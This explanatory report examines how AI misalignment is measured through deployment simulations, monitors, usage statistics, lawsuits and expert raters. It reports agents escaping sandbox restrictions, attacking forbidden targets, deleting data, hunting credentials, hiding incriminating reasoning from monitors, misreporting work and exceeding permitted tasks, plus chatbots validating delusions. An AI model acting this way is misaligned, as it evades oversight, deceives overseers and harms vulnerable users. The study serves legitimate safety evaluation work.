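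The search for new behaviors has a higher threshold because an audit may overlook a single example. The researchers assumed that their audit would find any behavior that occurred at least ten times among the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds of misbehavior. Under these assumptions, the audit would detect new misaligned behaviors that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, and it found none. There is little evidence that the audit would notice such behaviors. In a retrospective test, it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was only one behavior, and a fairly common one.

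The data also exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People may choose temporary chats for their most private subjects, so the sample could underrepresent the conversations in which a bad reply does the most damage.

### Whether the forecasts were made in advance

Everyone who carried out the study was evaluating their own employer's system, so they had a reason to want the method to work. They reduced this problem by publicly registering their forecasts and statistical tests, and by reporting the result that went against them. OpenAI's summary uses the word "preregistered", but the timing is more complicated than that.

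The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts. They first looked at the real rates the next day. They then found two errors in the data for the simpler methods and corrected them, which made the simulation look worse. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage:

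| Stage | Simulation against unchanged rates | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Better for 11 of 20 behaviors (p = 0.64) | Better for 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| After the update, before seeing the outcomes | Better for 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better for 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | Better for 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better for 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

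Each p-value is the chance of an average score at least this favorable if the simulation had no real advantage. The forecasts made before the release were not significantly better than either alternative at the usual 0.05 threshold. The final advantage over challenging prompts is barely significant, and the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

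If nobody on the team had seen the outcomes, as the researchers report, they could not have tuned the April forecasts to match them. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts. A stronger test would use the improved method to forecast how several future models will behave before their release, with someone outside OpenAI checking the results.

### A version for outside auditors

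Outside auditors can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, in place of ChatGPT's private conversations, which they can't replay. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their anonymized chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

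Predictions based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44 against rates in real ChatGPT use, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would do better on a given behavior 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is a modest result, but the WildChat conversations were two to three years old and came from people who had agreed to make them public.

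Auditors usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which makes it harder to tell a lie from a mistake. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the average error for misaligned behaviors rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when graders could not see the chain of thought, though this difference could be due to chance. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

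WildChat also can't make up for the shortness of the tests, because about two-thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3 percent the user only greeted the model. Forecasts were much worse for behaviors connected with tools and long tasks, such as misreporting completed work.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a language model judged their replies to be misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for high-stakes misbehavior, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Ordinary chats may therefore contain information about more serious failures. They also suggest that the rankings may agree because both mostly reflect common problems, such as weak handling of uncertainty.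 The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favored other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

Auditors still depend on companies to check whether a public dataset predicts their models' behavior, because the check requires the companies' private data. So far, OpenAI has done this only for its own models. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, so it may predict the behavior of other companies' models less well.

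### Agents that work for hours or days

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A short test may end before an agent starts to misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed some of the failures that appeared when a limited number of employees began using the model.

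Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case, the model had instructions to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted the results publicly. A test that stopped after a few attempts would have recorded that the restriction worked. Checking each action separately would not have been enough either, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

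OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Real use had revealed the failures before public release, after testing missed them.

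Tests based on past incidents can measure whether a developer has fixed a known problem, but they may provide little evidence about similar ones. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the company built a test with a forbidden target near the assigned one. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs with the most reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet in separate simulated cybersecurity exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. OpenAI, which reports both results, warns that a zero rate in one test does not show that a model will respect every boundary.

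The Institute's result is uncertain because Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment might be simulated. Astra may have attacked only because it had identified the environment as a simulation. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

Deployment simulation could cover a wider range of tasks, but agents are harder to replay than chats. The files and websites they used may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and picked which it judged to be real.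 It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all the extra information, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

OpenAI used a version of this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and replayed them with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for login credentials.

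The simulation also appeared less realistic than the chat version. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of tasks and Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work, which came from a mix of models. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain that difference, although the models may have recognized other tests without saying so. The monitor also relied on the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, so some of the apparent improvement could be misbehavior that the monitor missed.

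### A launch that testing stopped

Offline tests can be good enough to prevent a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

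NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up when a task became hard. A single score that combined persistence, honesty and respect for limits might have gone up. Because OpenAI examined these separately, the gain in persistence did not hide the other results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done.

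OpenAI knew what to look for in this case. Earlier in September, it had published tests of whether GPT-6 Astra respected restrictions and reported its work honestly, and that summer's incidents had made both problems hard to ignore. The decision is good evidence that targeted tests can find a known kind of failure in a new model, but much weaker evidence that they would find one nobody had thought of.

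OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions an upcoming Senate hearing and a request by Florida's attorney general for an injunction against new releases without external safety checks. News reports of the decision give no failure rates, so it is hard to judge whether the same results would have stopped a launch a year earlier. No one can compare the test results with the model's behavior in public use, because OpenAI shelved it. OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further for future versions of GPT-6, which may behave quite differently.

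## What records of real use reveal

OpenAI cannot learn how the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with the public, but every model it releases soon leaves a record of millions of real conversations, including users and situations that a test may have left out. A company can count conversations that show signs of trouble, and users, relatives and journalists can report individual cases. Neither kind of record shows by itself whether the chatbot caused any harm.

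### How many users show signs of a crisis

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many people show signs of three problems in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so very small percentages correspond to large numbers of people:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
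|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added up, because some users show more than one of these signs.

These figures measure users' states, not harm caused by the model. A person who was suicidal before opening ChatGPT counts in the second row whether the conversation helped, hurt or made no difference. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* notes that about one in eight young adults in the United States seriously considered suicide in 2024, so many users would have such thoughts whatever a chatbot did. Even attachment to ChatGPT may result partly from loneliness that began earlier.

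The estimates also depend on what people write, so someone who hides their distress isn't counted. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because being prone to delusions is different from showing signs of psychosis in a particular week.

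A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could range from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people every week.

The number of users has grown since then. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gave no new rates, and more than one billion in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At one billion users, the October 2025 rates would mean 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million in each of the other two rows. But the model and its users have changed, and OpenAI warned from the start that its estimates might change significantly.

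In its first report on teen use, from October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2 percent chat for more than three hours straight, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. The second figure is more useful here because a low average can hide a small group of very heavy users. Neither figure shows whether those long conversations did any harm.

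OpenAI's estimates of how its model responds come closer to measuring the model's own effect. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest update had reduced undesired responses in production traffic by 65 percent in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80 percent in those involving emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates before and after the update, so outsiders cannot work out how many people still got a bad answer. What counts as a bad answer is also debatable, since clinicians who judged for OpenAI whether responses were desirable agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

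### Why rare conditions are hard to count

OpenAI cautions that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the numbers it reports. Among a million users, a condition that affects 1 in 10,000 would affect 100 people. A detector with 99 percent sensitivity would flag 99 percent of the people with the condition. If the detector also had 99 percent specificity, it would correctly pass over 99 percent of everyone else.

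The detector flags 99 of the 100 people with the condition. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people. Only 99 of the 10,098 people it flags, about 1 percent, have the condition.

In general, if $p$ is the prevalence, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

Because false alarms matter far more than missed cases when a condition is this rare, the result depends mostly on specificity:

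| Specificity | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 99.999% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

A company that only wants a total can subtract the false alarms it expects, but it has to know the specificity extremely precisely. If the specificity were 98.99 percent instead of 99 percent, a million users with no real cases would produce 10,100 alarms, almost exactly as many as before. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point could therefore make the company count 100 cases that don't exist or miss all 100 that do.

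A detector with 99 percent specificity would have flagged at least 1 percent of users, far more than the 0.07 or 0.15 percent OpenAI reported, so OpenAI must have used a more specific detector or corrected the count. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that catching a useful share of real cases means tolerating some false alarms, but it doesn't give the detector's error rates or a margin of error for the estimates.

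Counting users instead of messages makes false alarms more likely, because each message is another chance to flag someone by mistake. If a detector wrongly flags only 1 message in 100,000, and each person sends 50 messages a week, it will wrongly flag about 0.05 percent of people without the condition each week. That is nearly as high as OpenAI's whole estimate for psychosis and mania.

Missed cases are even harder to count than false alarms. Reviewers can estimate false alarms by checking a sample of flagged users, but missed cases are among the users the detector didn't flag. If the detector missed half of the 100 people, those 50 would be among about 990,000 unflagged users, and reviewers would have to check about 20,000 users for every case they found.

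Statistical corrections don't help when a company wants to act on an individual alarm. ChatGPT's version for teenagers can alert parents when a child appears to be in danger, and a false alert could frighten a family or reveal something private. Requiring more evidence reduces such mistakes but delays real warnings. The Straits Times reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, tested the feature with more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts often came late or not at all. It received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI replied that many of the tests may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, which Common Sense Media disputes for some of the accounts.

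Researchers also disagree about what to count. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports that between 3 and 70 percent of AI users turn to it for their mental health. Their own rough estimate is 27 percent, but they caution that the sources and definitions vary too much for a precise answer. McBain and colleagues, who studied mental health discussions in public chatbot conversations, call for standardized reporting so that others can compare chatbots and track changes over time, according to a summary by Epocrates (2026). Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the gap in knowledge on the deliberate opacity of large technology companies.

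### Distorted beliefs and decisions in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined what happens between users and a chatbot instead of only looking for signs of distress. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work. A stronger one rated the rest for three kinds of distortion, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe:

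| Kind | When a conversation has potential for it | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot's answers could give the user false beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

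Severe potential of each kind therefore occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers calculate that the rate for reality distortion would mean about 76,000 a day. (It is a coincidence that this rate is so close to OpenAI's 0.07 percent for psychosis and mania, which is a share of weekly users, not of conversations.)

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. An overall average would therefore dilute any change in the more personal topics.

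Claude most often distorted users' views of reality by validating what they already believed. Fabrication was rare, so a benchmark that checks for invented facts would miss most of these cases. The beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings, for which a benchmark usually has no answer key. In one group of severe cases, users described a coincidence or technical glitch as evidence of a conspiracy, Claude emphatically agreed, and the users added more to the story. Most conversations with potential for reality distortion escalated this way, which a test of single replies would not detect.

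An interaction can have the potential for harm without causing any. The researchers compare this to a visit to a doctor, who has great influence over what a patient believes and does but may use it entirely for the patient's benefit. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to a partner may likewise be happy with the result. To find actual distortion, the researchers looked for evidence in the same conversation, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted because "it wasn't me".

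Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actual distortion a likely lower bound, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so. Many of the users with distorted beliefs did not seem to realize it. But false alarms could make the rates too high. If the classifier wrongly found signs of action distortion in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018 percent. Over 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but it could still confuse moderate with severe, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

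### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues separately analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had above-average approval.

The pattern changed when there were signs that users had adopted the chatbot's judgments or acted on its advice. Approval was then well below average for value judgment distortion and action distortion, but still above average for reality distortion. This makes sense, because someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone with a new false belief thinks they have learned something.

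The ratings don't show that distortion causes approval, because the researchers had no ratings from the same users for more careful answers. People who seek validation may give more thumbs-ups whatever the answer. Approval was lower after action distortion partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs of it.

Differences in who rates a conversation could have the same effect. Suppose 60 percent of users are satisfied in each of two groups of 1,000 conversations. In the first group, 5 percent of both satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating, so approval is 60 percent. In the second, 5 percent of satisfied users but only 2 percent of dissatisfied users leave one. That produces 30 thumbs-ups and 8 thumbs-downs, or 79 percent approval, although the same share of users are satisfied.

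The randomized experiments by Cheng and colleagues avoid these problems, and people in them also preferred answers that endorsed their behavior. The Claude ratings are useful mainly because they show a similar pattern among people using a real product for their own purposes. They do not show that Anthropic's training rewards distortion. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's own reward models to select the highest-rated of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, and this changed the rate of problematic answers little. But that result might not hold for a developer that trained directly on thumbs-ups.

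The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. New Claude models came out shortly before, but the rise was gradual and the researchers can't attribute it to a single cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and the mix of conversations they rated may also have changed as the models improved. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have such potential. If better models then eliminate 400 complaints about ordinary mistakes, the share rises from 5 to 8.3 percent, even though the number of conversations with such potential is still 50.

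### Individual cases and lawsuits

Individual reports can reveal problems that counts like these miss because nobody has decided to look for them. Such reports were among the first signs of trouble at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that in March 2025, Sam Altman and other executives received a flood of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar". OpenAI's investigators were already searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

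The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. A corporate recruiter in Toronto, for example, came to believe he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and ChatGPT advised him to warn national security agencies.

These cases can't provide a reliable rate of harm. Fifty people among 800 million weekly users would be 1 in 16 million, but reporters could not have found everyone who was harmed. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 people a week isn't a reliable estimate of harm either, because it includes people whose crises had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The number of people harmed could be almost anywhere between 50 and 560,000, or even higher, since a person can be harmed without showing signs of psychosis.

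The cases don't establish cause either. If 1 in 10,000 people had a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, so would 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Many of them would have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand, some about the delusions they were developing, and their conversations could look a lot like the ones in the newspaper.

Lawsuits add detail, but each side presents the facts that help its case. The best known concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, he began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had acted as his "suicide coach". Platformer reports that they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had also shortened its safety testing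 and weakened its self-harm protections to increase engagement.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It called the death a tragedy but said that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had violated its terms of use. Both sides could be partly right, because a chatbot can make an existing danger worse.

The conversations can be informative even while the question of cause is open. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline to Adam, but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. A benchmark that only checked whether the model mentioned a hotline would have passed many of its replies. Developers can look for the same kind of discouragement in other conversations, whatever a court decides about this one.

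Seven more parties sued OpenAI in November 2025, and by February 2026 a court had combined several mental health cases into one California proceeding. Digital Trends, citing an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, reports 13 or more suits over GPT-4o. It also mentions at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations, but cautions that these links don't prove the chatbot was the cause. The growth in lawsuits doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since publicity and the first suits may lead other families to contact a lawyer.

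### What drug monitoring does with similar reports

Drug regulators have long relied on the same kind of imperfect evidence. If a company tests a drug on 3,000 people before approval, a side effect that affects 1 in 10,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of occurring in the trial. Regulators therefore continue to collect reports from doctors and patients after approval. They treat an unusual cluster of reports as a reason to investigate, but not yet as proof that the drug is the cause.

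One common way to find a signal doesn't require knowing how many people take the drug. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular problem with the share for all other drugs:

$$\text{proportional reporting ratio}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the drug's reports with and without the problem, and $c$ and $d$ are the same for the other drugs. The same ratio could be computed for chatbots. If 30 of 200 complaints about one chatbot involved delusions, compared with 50 of 1,000 about its competitors, the ratio would be 15 percent divided by 5 percent, or 3. That would justify a closer look, but it could also result from a single newspaper story that prompted users of that chatbot to come forward.

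This comparison requires reports in a common format, but reports about chatbots are scattered among company inboxes, newspapers and court files. A pill's ingredients also stay the same, while a developer may replace a chatbot's model before enough reports accumulate.

Investigators of a suspected drug side effect also ask whether the symptoms went away when the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when the patient resumed it. With a chatbot, recovery after stopping is hard to interpret, because someone who stops using it during a crisis may also have gone to a hospital and started treatment. Deliberately having someone who had become psychotic resume using the chatbot, to see whether the symptoms return, would be unethical.

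In other ways, chatbot companies are better placed than drug makers. A drug company rarely sees what happens after a patient takes a pill, but a chatbot company may have the entire conversation and know which model wrote each reply. If it randomly assigned users to two versions, it could also compare the rates of serious problems in the two groups, although a warmer version might lead more people to disclose problems they already had.

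Once individual cases suggest what to look for, researchers can also test for it with simulated users, which puts no one at risk. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, used anonymized information about real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to make its simulated users more realistic. In August 2026 it reported on more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce tested every model with the same user profiles, a controlled comparison that is impossible in real use because no two people have the same conversation.

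In Transluce's conversations with simulated users, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania about 2 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o and two other older models. This supports the suspicion that GPT-4o's behavior made some crises worse, but it can't show what happened to any particular person. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, not in the apps that most people had used, and it designed many of the simulated users to be difficult cases. The percentages are therefore much better evidence of how the models differ than of how often real users had such conversations.

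## Why an expert tester can notice what the average hides

An expert tester can sometimes notice a problem before a release, when there are no records of real use yet, and from far fewer conversations than an A/B test collects. An A/B test records only the outcomes the developer chose beforehand, while a tester reads the replies and can object to anything in them.

### What twenty conversations can show

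Suppose a tester has 20 conversations with a new model. If each has a chance $p$ of containing some behavior, the chance that at least one contains it is $1-(1-p)^{20}$:

| How common the behavior is | Chance that 20 conversations show it | Conversations needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of conversations | 99.9% | 9 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | About 3,000 |
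| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | About 30,000 |

Expert testers are good at noticing a change in a model's manner, such as gushing praise, because it usually affects a large share of conversations. This makes them a useful complement to metrics when a behavior is common but nobody measures it. They are unlikely to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations unless they already suspect where to look.

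The tester's choice of topics also matters. If a model flatters people in 30 percent of conversations about personal plans and never in others, a tester who has only four conversations about personal plans has a 76 percent chance of seeing the flattery at least once, while a tester who asks 20 coding questions won't see it at all.

Seeing a behavior once is easier than noticing that it has become more common. Suppose the old model flatters users in 10 percent of conversations, and a tester becomes suspicious if at least five of 20 conversations contain flattery. If the new model flatters users in 30 percent of conversations, the tester has a 76 percent chance of becoming suspicious. If it flatters them in 15 percent, the chance falls to 17 percent, not far above the 4 percent for a model that hasn't changed. By the earlier sample-size rule, a developer would need to grade about 700 conversations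 per version to detect the smaller increase reliably.

Testers also have an advantage over ordinary users. Someone who asks about their own plan to quit a job may be pleased to hear that it's brilliant, but a tester who made up a bad plan knows the praise is wrong. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, especially when that person is the user.

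### How much each signal should change a developer's mind

A good A/B result may be almost no evidence about sycophancy. In this invented example, 10 percent of the updates that reach an A/B test are sycophantic. A sycophantic update has a 90 percent chance of a positive result, and a sound one has an 80 percent chance, since earlier tests have removed most of the weak candidates. Testers flag 60 percent of sycophantic updates and 15 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, the developer can expect these numbers:

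| Updates | Sycophantic | Sound | Share that are sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Positive A/B result | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| Positive A/B result, and testers flag it | 54 | 108 | 33% |
| Positive A/B result, and testers don't flag it | 36 | 612 | 6% |

The same calculation works for any signal if the developer uses odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{sycophantic}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{signal})}=\frac{P(\text{sycophantic})}{P(\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{sycophantic})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{sound})}$$

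The odds of sycophancy start at 1 to 9. The A/B result multiplies them by 0.9/0.8, which gives 1 to 8, and the flag multiplies them by 0.6/0.15, which gives 1 to 2. The A/B result barely changes the odds because it is about equally likely whether or not the update is sycophantic. It raises them slightly because users often approve of flattery.

A flag is less informative the more often testers object to sound updates. If they flag half of sound updates instead of 15 percent, a flag raises the probability that an update is unsound only from 11 to 13 percent.

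These figures assume that, among sycophantic updates, testers are as likely to flag the ones that won their A/B tests as the ones that lost, and that the same is true among sound updates. This assumption could easily be wrong. A model that is unusually warm but not sycophantic might please users and worry testers. If every sound update that testers wrongly flagged had also won its A/B test, the probability that the update is sycophantic after both signals would be 29 percent instead of 33 percent. Testers who already know about a good A/B result may also keep their doubts to themselves.

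A similar problem arises when several testers object. Five independent flags would raise the probability from 11 percent to over 99 percent. But if four of the testers were only agreeing with the first, the probability would be 33 percent, the same as with one flag.

With a 33 percent chance of being sycophantic, the update is still probably sound, so a flag is a better reason to investigate than to cancel the release. Suppose a sycophancy evaluation gives a bad score to 95 percent of sycophantic updates and 5 percent of sound ones. A bad score would raise the probability that the update is sycophantic to 90 percent, and a good score would lower it to about 3 percent. A developer with no time to investigate should hold the update back if releasing a sycophantic update would be more than twice as bad as delaying a sound one.

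### Whether experts agree with one another

The example treats "testers" as if they had one opinion, but experts often disagree. How good the 71 to 77 percent agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the clinicians agree on 74 percent of responses and each rejects half, chance alone gives 50 percent agreement and kappa is 0.48. With the same observed agreement, if each rejects only a fifth, chance gives 68 percent and kappa is 0.19.

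OpenAI describes its clinicians' reliability as "fair" but gives no kappa. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots acting as counselors, experts and a language model agreed 78 to 87 percent of the time on whether a dialogue was harmful, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found even less agreement among three psychiatrists. After a 90-minute training session, they rated 360 chatbot responses to fictional users on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm. Only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts than about responses to users with ADHD.

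Much of the disagreement was over standards. For how well a response made the chatbot's limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, and explained that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging their scores produces a number that neither of them would defend. (The 27 percent may also be low partly because many responses were similar in quality, which leaves little real variation to detect.)

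In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) got much better agreement between raters by using a detailed checklist. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user, with three rating each one. Some of the users were at risk of suicide. The checklist had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. A language model using the same checklist agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81.

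The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the checklist, and received feedback on their consistency during the study, so a more varied group might agree less. But the result suggests that experts can agree when they are told what to look for. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) similarly reports substantial agreement on responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, although its raters were not clinical experts.

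This agreement is possible because the checklist defines in advance what counts as harm. A language model can then apply it to thousands of conversations, which gives the developer a new metric. An expert's open-ended judgment is most useful for problems not yet on the list, but experts will probably also agree least about those problems.

Disagreement between experts matters less when the same experts compare two versions. A strict clinician is strict with both, so much of the strictness cancels out. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about single responses, but across more than 1,800 responses they found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. Their differences don't cancel out completely, though. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed more about whether GPT-5 made its limits clear than about whether the other three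 models did, so a new model's style can divide experts.

### How people compare with automated graders

People sometimes notice faults that automated graders miss. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two language models to judge whether AI tutors had given in to students' mistakes. Human reviewers found sycophancy in 520 of the 530 replies on which the models disagreed. They also checked 100 replies on which the models agreed, and found sycophancy that both models had missed in 10 of them. The difficult replies often mixed reassurance, hedging and partial correction. However, the reviewers were the researchers themselves, so these figures show that the models missed what the researchers meant by sycophancy, which other people might define differently.

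*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) compared how well a support chatbot performed with two kinds of simulated help seekers. Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the dialogues. Both the students and the automated grader scored the chatbot lower with the study's new, more varied help seekers, but the students' scores dropped more on four of the five skills. On one of those skills, the students' scores fell by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, while the automated grader's fell by 0.73. A developer that relied on the automated grader would have known about the problem but underestimated it.

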